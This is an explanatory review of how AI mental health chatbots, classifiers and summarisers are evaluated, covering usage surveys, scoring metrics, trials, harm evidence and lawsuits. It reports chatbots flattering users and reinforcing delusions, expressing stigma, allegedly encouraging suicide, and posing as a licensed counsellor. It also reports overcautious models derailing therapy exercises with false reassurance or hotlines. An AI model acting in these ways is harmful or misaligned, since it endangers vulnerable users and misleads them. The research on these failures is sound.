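# Evaluating AI mental health tools: clinical practice, social context and users' experience

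## AI mental health tools and the scores used to judge them

AI mental health tools screen people for mental illness, hold supportive or therapeutic conversations with them, or summarize their records for clinicians. Many current tools run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from very large amounts of text and generates text. Researchers and companies often judge these tools by technical scores, which they compute from a tool's outputs without observing what happens to anyone who uses it. Other methods are needed to find out whether people get better, stay safe or find the help they wanted.

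### Four examples

A screening classifier sorts text into categories. Suppose someone writes on a forum that they have not got out of bed since Friday and cannot see the point. A depression classifier gives the post a label, or a probability that its developers turn into a label by choosing a cut-off. The developers trained it on posts that were already labelled, so its output depends heavily on who labelled them, for example a psychiatrist after an interview or a student guessing from the post alone.

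Therabot is a therapeutic chatbot from Dartmouth College. Users type freely, and an LLM replies along the lines of third-wave cognitive behavioural therapy, a family of talking therapies that adds mindfulness and acceptance to the older focus on thoughts and habits. Earlier products were more rigid. Woebot, founded in 2017 and discontinued in 2025, seems to have relied on scripts to the end, according to Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*. An evaluator could in principle read every line of a script, but can't read every possible reply from a program that composes each one afresh.

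ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose chatbots that were not built as mental health tools, but people use them as such, including people already seeking treatment. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) surveyed new patients at a German university hospital's psychotherapy clinic. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1%) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of the 121 who had done so in what they regarded as a personal crisis, 82 found it unhelpful. The distinction between general-purpose and purpose-built tools is also not clear-cut. Golden and Aboujaoude mention a persona called "Licensed CBT Therapist" on the platform Character.ai, with a reported total of nearly 20 million chats.

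A session summariser drafts a note from the transcript of a therapy session, so that the therapist can read half a page instead of a fifty-minute transcript. In *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026) sort tools by purpose into assessment, intervention and information synthesis. They warn that a session summary may agree with an expert's and still omit something critical to safety.

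### How many people use them

Most figures on use are for chatbots, because people can report talking to one but may not know that software has scored or summarised their words. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which estimates of the share of AI users who use it for mental health ranged from 3% to 70%.

Part of that spread comes from how researchers find their respondents. A representative survey starts from a random sample of the whole population. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) explains that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, mails invitations to randomly chosen postal addresses, asks for the adult with the next birthday, and weights the answers to match the population. A convenience sample takes whoever is easy to reach, such as members of a commercial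 online panel or students on a course, who may well use chatbots more than the general population does. Random samples can also be skewed, because Pew's cumulative response rate is 3% after refusals and dropouts, and weighting corrects only for the traits that pollsters measure.

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found in a representative survey that 16% of adults had sought information or advice about their mental health from AI in the past year. The share was 28% among those aged 18 to 29, and 30% among uninsured adults compared with 14% among insured adults. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), also based on a representative survey, found that 10% of adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice. The two organisations polled within the same fortnight, so the gap probably reflects wording more than any change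 in habits. For example, KFF would count someone who looks up the side effects of an antidepressant, but Pew might not.

Use is higher among young people. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025, through a panel that recruits households at random. Of those surveyed, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, equivalent to about 8 million people. Among these users, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 63.3% had told no one. An earlier survey by the same team, worded slightly differently, found 13.1%. The team dates that survey to 2024, but *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* reports that it took place in February and March 2025, so the rise took about eight months.

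Surveys using convenience samples report much higher rates of use. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, 35.2% of 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 from a commercial online panel used AI for mental health support at least once in a typical week. This weekly share is higher than KFF's yearly share even for the youngest adults. The two figures are unlikely to both be accurate for US adults under 50, and KFF's is more credible because of its sampling. Golden and Aboujaoude cite a survey of 499 US adults with self-identified mental health conditions, also a nonprobability sample, in which 48.7% had used tools like ChatGPT for help.

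Researchers also differ in whom and what they count. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health, which is a smaller group than a third of all adults. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* puts past-year use at 33% of 2,028 participants, under a definition that includes companionship and social interaction.

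Companies can use their own records to estimate how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million weekly users. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups overlap. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the 0.15% share held, it would then represent about 1.35 million people. OpenAI cautioned that its estimates might change materially, because these conversations are so rare that small differences in method have large effects on the count.

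Estimates of how often people discuss mental health with AI can depend heavily on what counts as a mental health conversation. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. It found that 0.21% involved an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, while 4.90%, about 23 times as many, had some mental health content.

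In the survey of 12- to 21-year-olds, 91.7% of those who had asked chatbots for advice called it somewhat or very helpful. McBain and colleagues say such ratings may reflect the chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree rather than the quality of the advice.

### Scores for classifiers

The example here is a classifier that McBain, Zhang and colleagues built to detect mental health as a topic, not depression in a person. They compared its labels with those of human reviewers on 370 randomly chosen conversations and published the results as percentages. The counts below are reconstructed to fit those percentages.

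| | Reviewers: mental health | Reviewers: another topic |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: mental health | 33 | 16 |
| Classifier: another topic | 5 | 316 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct. Here it is 33 plus 316 out of 370, or 94%. A program that labelled every conversation "another topic" would find none of the conversations about mental health, but its accuracy would still be 90%, because it would be right in 332 cases.

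Precision and recall show the difference. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, here 33 of 49, or 67%. Recall is the share of items worth finding that the classifier found, here 33 of 38, or 87%. Medical papers call precision "positive predictive value" and recall "sensitivity". They pair sensitivity with specificity, the share of unaffected cases that a test correctly does not flag (316 of 332, or 95%). Lowering the cut-off usually raises recall but lowers precision. OpenAI says it accepts some false positives to raise recall when it searches for conversations about suicide. Precision also drops as the condition becomes rarer.

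F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This classifier's F1 score is 0.76. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a developer cannot get a high score by flagging everything. But F1 counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Few clinicians would accept that weighting for a tool that looks for suicide risk, and F1 does not allow a different one.

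### Scores for generated text

A chatbot's reply or a session summary has no single right answer, so developers often compare it with a reference text written by a person and count the words the two share. BLEU, which IBM researchers devised for machine translation, measures how much of the program's text also occurs in the reference. It calculates the share of single words and of two-, three- and four-word sequences that match, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the score if the text is shorter than the reference. ROUGE came from research on automatic summaries and, in its basic form, measures the share of the reference that appears in the program's text. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of consecutive words.

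Suppose a user feels well again and wants to stop taking an antidepressant. A clinician writes this reference reply: "You should not stop taking your medication without talking to your doctor first." Two chatbots answer as follows.

| Chatbot's reply | Its words that occur in the reference | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| You should stop taking your medication without talking to your doctor first. | 12 of 12 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
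| Please call the clinic before changing the dose; quitting suddenly can make people quite ill. | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0 |

The dangerous reply contains 12 of the reference's 13 words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.92. For BLEU, all 12 of its single words match, as do 10 of its 11 pairs, 8 of its 10 triples and 7 of its 9 runs of four. The geometric mean of these proportions is 0.87, and the penalty for being one word shorter than the reference lowers the BLEU score to 0.80. The sensible reply scores zero on both because it gives the clinician's advice in different words.

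Word-overlap scores also miss errors less extreme than a missing "not". They work tolerably when good answers resemble one another, as translations of the same sentence often do, but good replies to a person in distress can differ in almost every word. Developers can add more reference replies, which helps sensible replies score higher but doesn't lower the scores of dangerous ones. Summaries have the same problem, because a note that leaves out one sentence about a stockpile of pills loses very little overlap.

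### Validity, reliability and agreement

Psychologists have long judged measurements by their validity and reliability. Validity is the degree to which a test or tool measures or does what its makers say it does. Reliability is the degree to which its results stay the same when they should, whether across time, raters or repeated runs. A classifier that gives the same post the same score every time is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of depression if it is responding to swear words. An unreliable tool also lacks validity, because a score that changes from run to run cannot measure anything stable in the person.

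Reliability between human raters needs some care, because people agree by accident. The two reviewers in the study of public ChatGPT conversations gave the same label to 94% of the 370. But both put most conversations under "another topic", so two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 83% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

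Here kappa is 0.11 divided by 0.17, or 0.65. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Diel and colleagues had a similar result when two coders sorted patients' written comments, with 97.4% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.67. Kappa can understate agreement when one category is very rare, so it is best to look at both raw agreement and kappa.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers use it when there are more than two raters or when some ratings are missing. They can also set it to treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5.

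The intraclass correlation suits numerical ratings, such as empathy on a scale from 1 to 10. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies, rather than from differences between raters and noise. It has several versions, some measuring consistency and others absolute agreement. If one clinician always scores two points below another, consistency can still be high, but absolute agreement will fall.

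### The PHQ-9 and the randomised trial

None of these statistics measures whether users feel better. To find that out, researchers need to measure symptoms, and a common measure for depression is the PHQ-9, a self-report questionnaire. Its nine items ask how often, over the past two weeks, the person has had problems such as low mood, poor sleep or little interest in things. The ninth item asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total between 0 and 27. Clinicians often treat a total of 10 or more as a reason to look further, but it is not a diagnosis.

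Some chatbots now administer the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that researchers tested with fixed wording and order. Golden and Aboujaoude argue that a model that paraphrases the items may change how people answer them, so scores from chatbots are provisional until someone compares the chatbot format with the original.

A falling PHQ-9 score does not show that a tool worked. People tend to look for help when they feel at their worst, and many would improve over the following weeks without the tool. A randomised controlled trial addresses this by randomly assigning people to the tool or a comparison condition and comparing their outcomes. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a clear difference at the end suggests that the tool caused it.

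The meaning of the difference depends on what the comparison group received. Researchers randomly assigned 210 adults to use the Therabot chatbot or join a waiting list. Symptoms fell further among Therabot users, but as Golden and Aboujaoude point out, comparison with a waiting list cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effects of attention and of expecting to improve. Comparison with a chatbot that provides as much attention but no therapy would come closer.

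## Why evaluations are fragmented and what technical scores miss

Few evaluations of AI mental health tools include a randomised trial. In computational linguistics, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, about half of the papers on mental health report only technical scores such as accuracy, F1, BLEU or ROUGE. Reviews of the medical literature have also found few studies that follow patients.

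### The survey of 135 papers

The figure for computational linguistics comes from Arnaout and colleagues. In November 2025, they searched the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the field's main conferences, for papers from the previous five years with "mental health", "mental disorder", "mental illness", "therapy" or "psychiatry" in the title or abstract. They found 152 papers and removed those that mentioned mental health only in passing. Of the 135 that remained, 36% were from 2025.

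Two coders, a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student who had both worked on AI for mental health, read the papers. For each paper, they recorded the kind of metrics used, whether people judged the system's output, and whether any of those people were mental health experts. They also noted whether the judges' guidelines were shared and whether the paper discussed the limits of its evaluation. Both coders coded the same half of the papers, with a kappa of 0.67, which researchers usually call substantial agreement. The postdoc settled disagreements after a closer reading. Some disagreements were over papers that discussed limitations broadly but mentioned evaluation only briefly, so the figure for how many papers discussed the limits of their evaluation is probably the least certain.

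Some of the percentages in the preprint are inconsistent, but its appendix lists the coding for each paper, so readers can recalculate them.

| Practice | Percentage in the preprint | Count from its appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Only technical scores | 50% | at least 71 of 135 papers (53%) |
| No human evaluation | 52% in a table, 54% in the text | 70 of 135 papers (52%) |
| Human evaluation without mental health experts | 29% | 21 of the 65 papers with human evaluation (32%) |
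| Evaluation guidelines not shared | 17% | 12 of the 65 papers with human evaluation (18%) |
| Limits of the evaluation not discussed | 36% | 48 of 135 papers (36%) |

The appendix lists 21 papers in which only non-experts judged the output, or 16% of all 135. The 29% is easy to misread as a share of the whole set, which would be about 39 papers. Mental health experts judged the output in 44 papers, about a third. Their involvement is growing, up from 19 of the 86 papers before 2025 to 25 of the 49 papers from 2025.

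Arnaout and colleagues also sorted a random sample of 60 papers by stage. They placed 68% in an exploratory stage of technical checks and 32% in a validation stage, with expert judgment or user studies. These two stages account for the whole sample, so none of the papers examined a tool in routine use.

These numbers may leave out clinical trials, because the survey covers one archive and teams would more likely publish trials in medical journals. "No human evaluation" is also a harsh description of some classifier papers, because clinicians may have supplied the labels used to score the classifier. Arnaout and colleagues say they do not expect conference papers to describe tools ready for a clinic. But most of the five studies they picked as case studies, partly for their rigour, lacked an explicit evaluation of safety or fairness.

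### How few studies test clinical benefit

Medical reviewers have asked more narrowly how many studies test clinical efficacy, meaning whether patients' condition improves. A much-quoted figure, 16%, comes from a 2025 review by Hua and colleagues. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this figure is for studies of LLM-based chatbots, and that half of the studies of rule-based chatbots tested clinical efficacy.

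The 16% that Hua and colleagues report is a share of studies, not of chatbots on the market. Several studies may examine the same chatbot, and the count leaves out chatbots that nobody has studied, so the share of available chatbots that anyone has tested could be much lower. The figure also includes tests that found no benefit. Suhas and colleagues describe the statistic correctly in one passage, but their abstract calls it 16% of "LLM-based chatbot interventions".

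The fall from 50% to 16% may reflect how recent many of the studies are, rather than carelessness among researchers. LLM-based chatbots made up 45% of new chatbot studies by 2024, and researchers usually try out a prototype before they organise a trial. The share may rise as trials now under way are published. Until then, people are using the newer chatbots with less clinical evidence behind them than the older ones had.

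A scoping review by Gaus and colleagues, which Suhas and colleagues also cite, found that researchers screened the output for harmful or counter-therapeutic content in 16% of studies of client-facing tools. This figure is separate from the earlier 16%. Only 18% of the studies had a protocol for detecting acute risk such as self-harm. A study without such a protocol could report good results while a participant was in danger.

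Other reviews have similar findings. *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, a 2025 systematic review, covers 55 papers on LLMs in mental health care. Of these, 37 dealt with technical feasibility, such as how accurately a model detects depressive symptoms in text, and 14 were reviews, opinion pieces or surveys. Four assessed effects on treatment, and only two of the four included diagnosed patients.

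Wang, Bhanushali and colleagues (2025) used stricter inclusion criteria in *Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* and found only eight studies. In six of them, researchers gave a model questions or case descriptions and rated its responses. The other two had human participants: 24 hospital outpatients who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day over two weeks, and seven trainee counsellors who answered a survey.

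The results differed by method. Two mental health professionals rated ChatGPT's answers to common therapy questions as accurate, clear and relevant. Of the 24 outpatients, 19 said it helped them manage their symptoms, but 19 reported problems with its accuracy or reliability. Both groups could be right, because the professionals read replies to prepared questions, while the patients asked about their own problems every day for two weeks.

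### Why evaluators measure different things

The developer of the program that drafts notes from therapy sessions wants to know whether a draft resembles an expert's summary, and can get an answer in an afternoon by computing ROUGE over a few hundred transcripts. A therapist wants to know whether the draft left out the patient's remark about saving up pills. A health service researcher asks whether therapists still use the program after three months and whether it saves them any time. The company that sells it needs results to show a hospital's purchasing department before the end of the year. Each of them could publish a favourable evaluation of the program, but nobody could combine the results because the evaluations would have no measure in common.

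Arnaout and colleagues trace the problem to a disconnect between the communities that build, use and regulate these tools. Developers look for a good score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Clinicians look for changes in symptoms, daily functioning and safety over time. Researchers who study how services adopt new tools look at trust, workflow and who gets access. These groups often meet late in a project, if at all, when the developer has usually already chosen the data and metrics.

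Evaluations are probably fragmented because academic developers, clinicians and companies have different incentives. Academic developers need conference papers, and reviewers can most easily compare a new system with an old one when both have a score on the same test set. Recruiting patients takes ethical approval, money and clinical partners, and may do little to get the paper accepted. Clinicians get no credit for a high F1 score but remain responsible for the patient if the tool misses something. Companies have good reason to measure what customers ask about, such as satisfaction and repeat use, and less reason to publish results that would put customers off.

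Companies also hold the data that outsiders would need. OpenAI used its own classifiers and records to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has independently verified these estimates. University researchers who want to study such conversations have to rely on volunteers, public datasets or invented prompts.

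Evaluations also lag behind the products they assess. Wang and colleagues searched for studies in June 2024 and published their review in May 2025, which is not slow by academic standards. ChatGPT-3.5 was the most common model in those studies, and two tested Bard, which Google has since renamed Gemini. Clinical trials take even longer because researchers must recruit participants, follow them for weeks or months and get the results through peer review. If a company replaces the model behind a chatbot, which it can do in a day, the trial's results apply to a product that no longer exists in the same form.

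Even researchers who study the same problem may measure it differently. Diel, Torous and colleagues found that some teams studying emotional dependence on chatbots had adapted questionnaires about smartphone or internet addiction, while others had written their own. Some of these questionnaires don't separate reliance on a chatbot for tasks from emotional attachment to it. In one survey, 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence, but that percentage depends on the thresholds the team chose for its own questionnaire. Another team's questionnaire could produce a very different percentage for the same people.

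### The case for technical scores

The most obvious advantage of technical scores is their lower cost. Suhas and colleagues used LLMs to make more than 5,000 judgments of chatbots' responses. At two minutes per judgment, a clinician would have needed about 170 hours. Few research groups could pay for that once, let alone each time a company released a new model.

Automated tests are also repeatable. A developer can run the same test before and after an update and see within hours whether the new version misses more messages about suicide. No trial can make that comparison so quickly. If a company updates its model every few months, automated test results may be the only evidence about the current version.

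Automated tests also put no one at risk. A tester can send a chatbot a thousand messages written as if by someone in crisis without exposing any patient to a harmful reply. It would be unethical to randomly assign suicidal people to a chatbot that researchers suspected was dangerous. For some questions about harm, then, a test with invented users is a sensible first experiment and may be the only ethical one.

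For some tools, the technical score comes close to measuring what matters. If a program's only job is to pass worrying messages to a human reviewer, its recall on realistic messages largely shows whether it does that job. Automated judges' ratings can also track experts' ratings fairly closely. *Decision Support Framework for Quality Assurance and Enhancement of Therapeutic Artificial Intelligence* cites work in which the combined ratings of several LLMs correlated with experts' ratings at above 0.80. But a judge whose ratings correlate closely with experts' can still be consistently too lenient and pass replies that the experts would fail.

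Arnaout and colleagues partly accept this argument. For researchers without access to a clinic, they recommend simulated patients, checks for bias across invented personas, and LLM judges that follow clinical criteria. They regard these as partial substitutes and ask researchers to limit their claims accordingly. A team with only an F1 score could say that its classifier separates two sets of forum posts, but not that it detects depression. The score would be just as useful, and a clinic that read the paper would know what it still had to test.

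### What a high score can hide

An average score can hide rare but serious failures in a chatbot's replies, just as accuracy can hide them in a classifier's labels. Suppose an evaluator takes one message from each of 1,000 ChatGPT users, two of whom are planning suicide (close to the rate OpenAI estimated), and the chatbot answers everyone well except those two. It would still score 99.8%. To reveal such failures, the evaluator could add more crisis messages and report their results separately.

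Fluency can also mislead. *Decision Support Framework for Quality Assurance and Enhancement of Therapeutic Artificial Intelligence* notes that studies have consistently found that text-overlap scores correlate weakly with human judgment in conversational or clinical settings. Suhas and colleagues describe their earlier comparison of real and artificial therapy transcripts. The two sets scored almost the same on a standard readability formula (89.2 and 88.1), but they differed significantly in how often and when the therapist checked the patient's level of distress, which is part of what makes the treatment safe.

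The treatment was prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. With a therapist's guidance, the patient recounts the traumatic memory in detail and stays with the distress instead of avoiding it. A therapist who steps in too early to calm the patient may defeat the purpose of the exercise, even if doing so looks kind.

In a 2026 test, Suhas and colleagues gave four LLMs 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure therapy at four levels of severity. Three LLM judges scored the responses. All four models scored between about 0.91 and 1.00 for acknowledging what the patient said. But at the highest severity, three of the four scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness, and two scored zero for following the treatment protocol. The models interrupted the exposure to calm the patient, offered false reassurance, or inserted crisis hotlines into a controlled exercise.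 An evaluator who measured only acknowledgement would have rated all four as nearly perfect.

The team ran a similar test on cognitive restructuring, in which a patient learns to examine and rephrase a distorted thought. The test used 146 exercises and 29 rewritten versions in which the patient was in a worse state. One model's task completion rate fell from 92% to 71% on the harder versions.

Suhas and colleagues attribute the failures to safety training, in which developers reward a model for cautious and agreeable replies. That seems plausible, but models might fail in much the same way if they had seen very few transcripts of exposure therapy. The judges were also LLMs, so the evidence against superficial scores itself relies on automated scores, though more clinically informed ones.

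When someone types a traumatic memory into ChatGPT alone, outside a controlled exercise, stopping to calm them down or mentioning a hotline may be the right thing to do. Suhas and colleagues count this as a failure because they tested the models as therapists. The same reply could be good in a general-purpose chatbot and bad in a purpose-built tool, so evaluators need to decide what the tool is for before they can score the reply.

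Even safety scores can miss dangerous errors. A common one is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines to answer. Suhas and colleagues cite work in which models trained to refuse often failed to notice factual errors in clinical documents. A session summariser built on such a model might have an excellent refusal rate and still copy a wrong dose into a patient's notes.

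### Chatbots compared with therapists

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (April 2025), Moore and colleagues tested whether LLMs, including GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, could meet the standards of a therapeutic relationship. They examined whether the models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and how they replied to serious symptoms in realistic therapy settings.

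The models expressed stigma, most strongly towards people with alcohol dependence and schizophrenia, according to a summary by Golden and Aboujaoude. They also responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts, while licensed therapists responded appropriately at least nine times in ten. The models did worst on delusions, which they sometimes encouraged. Moore and colleagues think the likely cause was sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user. Larger and newer models had the same problems.

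A reply that treats a delusion as fact could easily score well on word overlap, fluency or warmth. Suppose a man writes that his neighbours are sending him coded threats through the television, and a chatbot replies that this must be frightening and that he is wise to keep a record of the messages. The reply is fluent and attentive, but it reinforces the delusion. A therapist would acknowledge the fear without confirming the threats, and an evaluator needs some clinical knowledge to see why that difference matters.

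The one-in-five figure comes from clinically sensitive prompts, which researchers choose because they are hard, so it does not mean that one in five ordinary conversations goes wrong. It also describes models from early 2025. Moore and colleagues argue that a bond between therapist and client requires human characteristics, such as an identity and a personal stake in the outcome. Improving the model would not address this, but the objection may not matter to someone who mainly wants fewer panic attacks.

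Newer tests have had mixed results. Diel, Torous and colleagues found that chatbots typically provide adequate safety information when a user asks about suicide. But in the studies they reviewed, chatbots both overestimated and underestimated the severity of cases compared with professionals, and quality varied widely across 14 popular chatbots. In one test with simulated users whose delusions grew worse, every model could reinforce the delusions to some degree, and did so more readily when the user only hinted at them. OpenAI added safeguards to ChatGPT in October 2025, but early independent analyses still found risks.

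Some of the failures that Suhas and colleagues reported in 2026 were of the opposite kind, with models often too quick to calm the patient or bring up a crisis service. The studies used different models and tasks, so they do not establish a trend. But the contrast suggests that a developer who trains a chatbot to be more cautious should also check whether it has become less useful as therapy, which a single safety score would not show.

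### What researchers know about harm

A bad reply in a test does not show that a person was harmed. In a review that appeared in August 2026, Diel, Torous and colleagues set out to collect the evidence on harm itself. They searched five databases and other sources, screened 3,137 articles and kept 119 on LLM-based chatbots and harm to mental health. These include empirical studies, theoretical papers and editorials.

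| Topic | Articles | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harms in general | 32 | Argument and speculation |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | Tests with invented prompts (18 articles) |
| Reliance on chatbots for thinking tasks | 15 | Interviews, correlations and a few experiments |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | Correlations from surveys (19 articles) |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Argument, and one test with simulated users |

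The best-supported harm is to people's performance on thinking tasks, but psychosis gets the most attention. A few experiments suggest that people who hand such a task to a chatbot do worse on similar tasks afterwards, although the evidence on critical thinking is contradictory. Six of the seven articles on psychosis are conceptual. They draw on individual cases to describe ways a chatbot might feed a delusion, for instance by agreeing with it or keeping someone awake at night, but they don't establish how often this happens or whether the chatbot was the cause.

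Diel, Torous and colleagues say it is unclear how often chatbots produce false information, biased replies or flattery in conversations about mental health, or how such replies affect users. Some users may act on bad advice, while others may notice it and ignore it. No one has established a causal link between inappropriate replies and users' mental health. The paper included only one survey on mental health support, which suggested that harmful content was rare for regular users.

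Cause and effect are particularly hard to separate in research on emotional dependence. Many surveys find that heavy or dependent users of chatbots are lonelier, more anxious or more depressed, but people may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents over time found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. In a randomised trial with 981 participants, the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Both results fit distress leading to heavy use at least as well as heavy use leading to distress, though neither rules out that chatbots make things worse for a minority of users.

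The review covered only harms and left out articles on benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. It included preprints and did not grade the quality of individual studies. Agreement between raters on which articles to include was moderate (kappa = 0.44), mainly because they differed over how much harm an article had to discuss. Another team with the same search results might have chosen a noticeably different set.

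No one can responsibly say whether chatbots harm one user in a hundred or one in a million. Companies can't treat the lack of evidence as proof of safety either, because hardly anyone has done the studies that would detect the harm. Most of the tests in the review start a new conversation with no history, but real users often have months of earlier chats, and replies can get worse as a conversation goes on.

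### Lawsuits over suicide and delusions

Some of the most serious claims of harm are now before the courts. Suhas and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which legal action followed the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot on Character.AI. Since then, OpenAI has faced a series of lawsuits over ChatGPT. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that a Canadian mother sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US court on 11 June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter to kill herself. In the complaint, she blames the chatbot's design, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

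In July a Californian man with bipolar disorder filed a suit in San Francisco. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports his claim that ChatGPT, because it lacked safeguards, drove him deeper into the intense delusions he shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide. On 16 October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI in the same city. The plaintiffs accuse the company of negligence, and one suit concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

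All of these are allegations. In August 2026 Diel, Torous and colleagues wrote that no court had decided whether the claims in such lawsuits were true, and the October suits are more recent. A complaint presents one side's account, and lawyers choose which parts of a conversation to quote. Even a full transcript would show only what the chatbot and the person wrote, not what the person would have done otherwise.

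Nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the number of lawsuits, either. ChatGPT has so many users that some will die by suicide in any given week, and some of those will have talked to the chatbot beforehand, even if it contributed to none of the deaths. It may also have contributed to deaths that never led to a lawsuit because the family did not know about the conversations. In the US survey, most of the young people who had asked a chatbot for advice had told no one.

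Evaluators can still use the suits to decide what to test. The plaintiffs describe people in acute distress or with a serious mental illness who confided in a general-purpose chatbot with no clinician involved. Most studies in the reviews above used prepared questions, and very few followed anyone in that situation.

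## Defining the tool's purpose and choosing what to test

People in acute distress confide in chatbots that weren't designed to support them, so evaluators can't rely on the product description to decide which situations to test. Evaluators should start by writing a short statement of the tool's purpose, before they choose any metrics.

The statement covers the tool's function, its users, the setting, the developer's claims and other foreseeable uses. For a session summariser, it might record that the tool drafts notes from transcripts and that therapists have ten minutes between appointments to check the notes. It might also record the developer's claim that the tool will save each therapist an hour a day, and that a manager might later use the notes to compare therapists. Each entry suggests a test. If therapists have ten minutes, for example, the evaluator should find out how many errors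 they catch in that time, because an expert with more time would catch more.

Claims are best copied word for word from the website, the sales presentation and the tool's first screen, since these sources may contradict one another. *Is This Chatbot Safe and Evidence-Based?* (Parks, Travers and colleagues, 2025) describes a Character.AI chatbot that introduced itself as a licensed counsellor with experience going back to 1999, while small print at the bottom told users to treat its words as fiction. Other claims are too vague to test. Lyra Health markets its chatbot as "clinical-grade", a term that Golden and Aboujaoude say has no agreed definition. An evaluator can ask the company what measurable result it means and write that down instead.

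### Why observed use counts

Golden and Aboujaoude argue that the requirements for a tool should depend on what its developer claims and how people are observed to use it, regardless of its marketing category. Users may describe their panic attacks to a product even if the company calls it a wellness companion. Labels also miss general-purpose chatbots that can be used for mental health support. Parks and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3 million chatbots in OpenAI's online store that were not meant for this purpose but would take on the role if a user asked. Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues report in *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks* that users had held more than 205 million conversations with a Character.AI persona called "Psychologist" by July 2025.

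A tool's function can also change while its name stays the same. Tessa was a scripted chatbot about eating disorders that the US National Eating Disorders Association offered to the public. Flathers and colleagues write that an upgrade added generative AI, allegedly without the knowledge of the researchers behind Tessa, and that the chatbot then gave users dieting content. The statement of purpose should therefore include the tool's version and the date.

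A developer could reasonably object that people may type anything into any text box, and that running a clinical trial for every recipe app is impossible. Strict rules might also take away the only help some people have. One patient told Parks and colleagues that the alternative to a chatbot was no care at all, though these researchers work for Unmind, which sells a mental health chatbot. Golden and Aboujaoude would address these concerns with tiers. Every conversational mental health tool would have to meet basic requirements on transparency, privacy, crisis referral and marketing claims, and further evidence requirements would increase with the tool's risk and function.

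They do not say how common a use must be before it counts as a function. A reasonable rule is to test any common use, and any rare use in which a bad reply could lead to a death. By that rule, ChatGPT needs tests with suicidal users even though they are a fraction of one percent of its weekly users. A new product has no record of use, so its evaluators will have to guess its uses from similar products and correct those guesses after a pilot.

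### Three purposes and four questions

Arnaout and colleagues propose a scheme that helps evaluators choose tests once a tool's purpose is clear. It combines three purposes (assessment, intervention and information synthesis) with four questions, which cover validity, reliability, implementation and maintenance. The first two questions come from psychological measurement, and the last two from research on how services adopt new methods.

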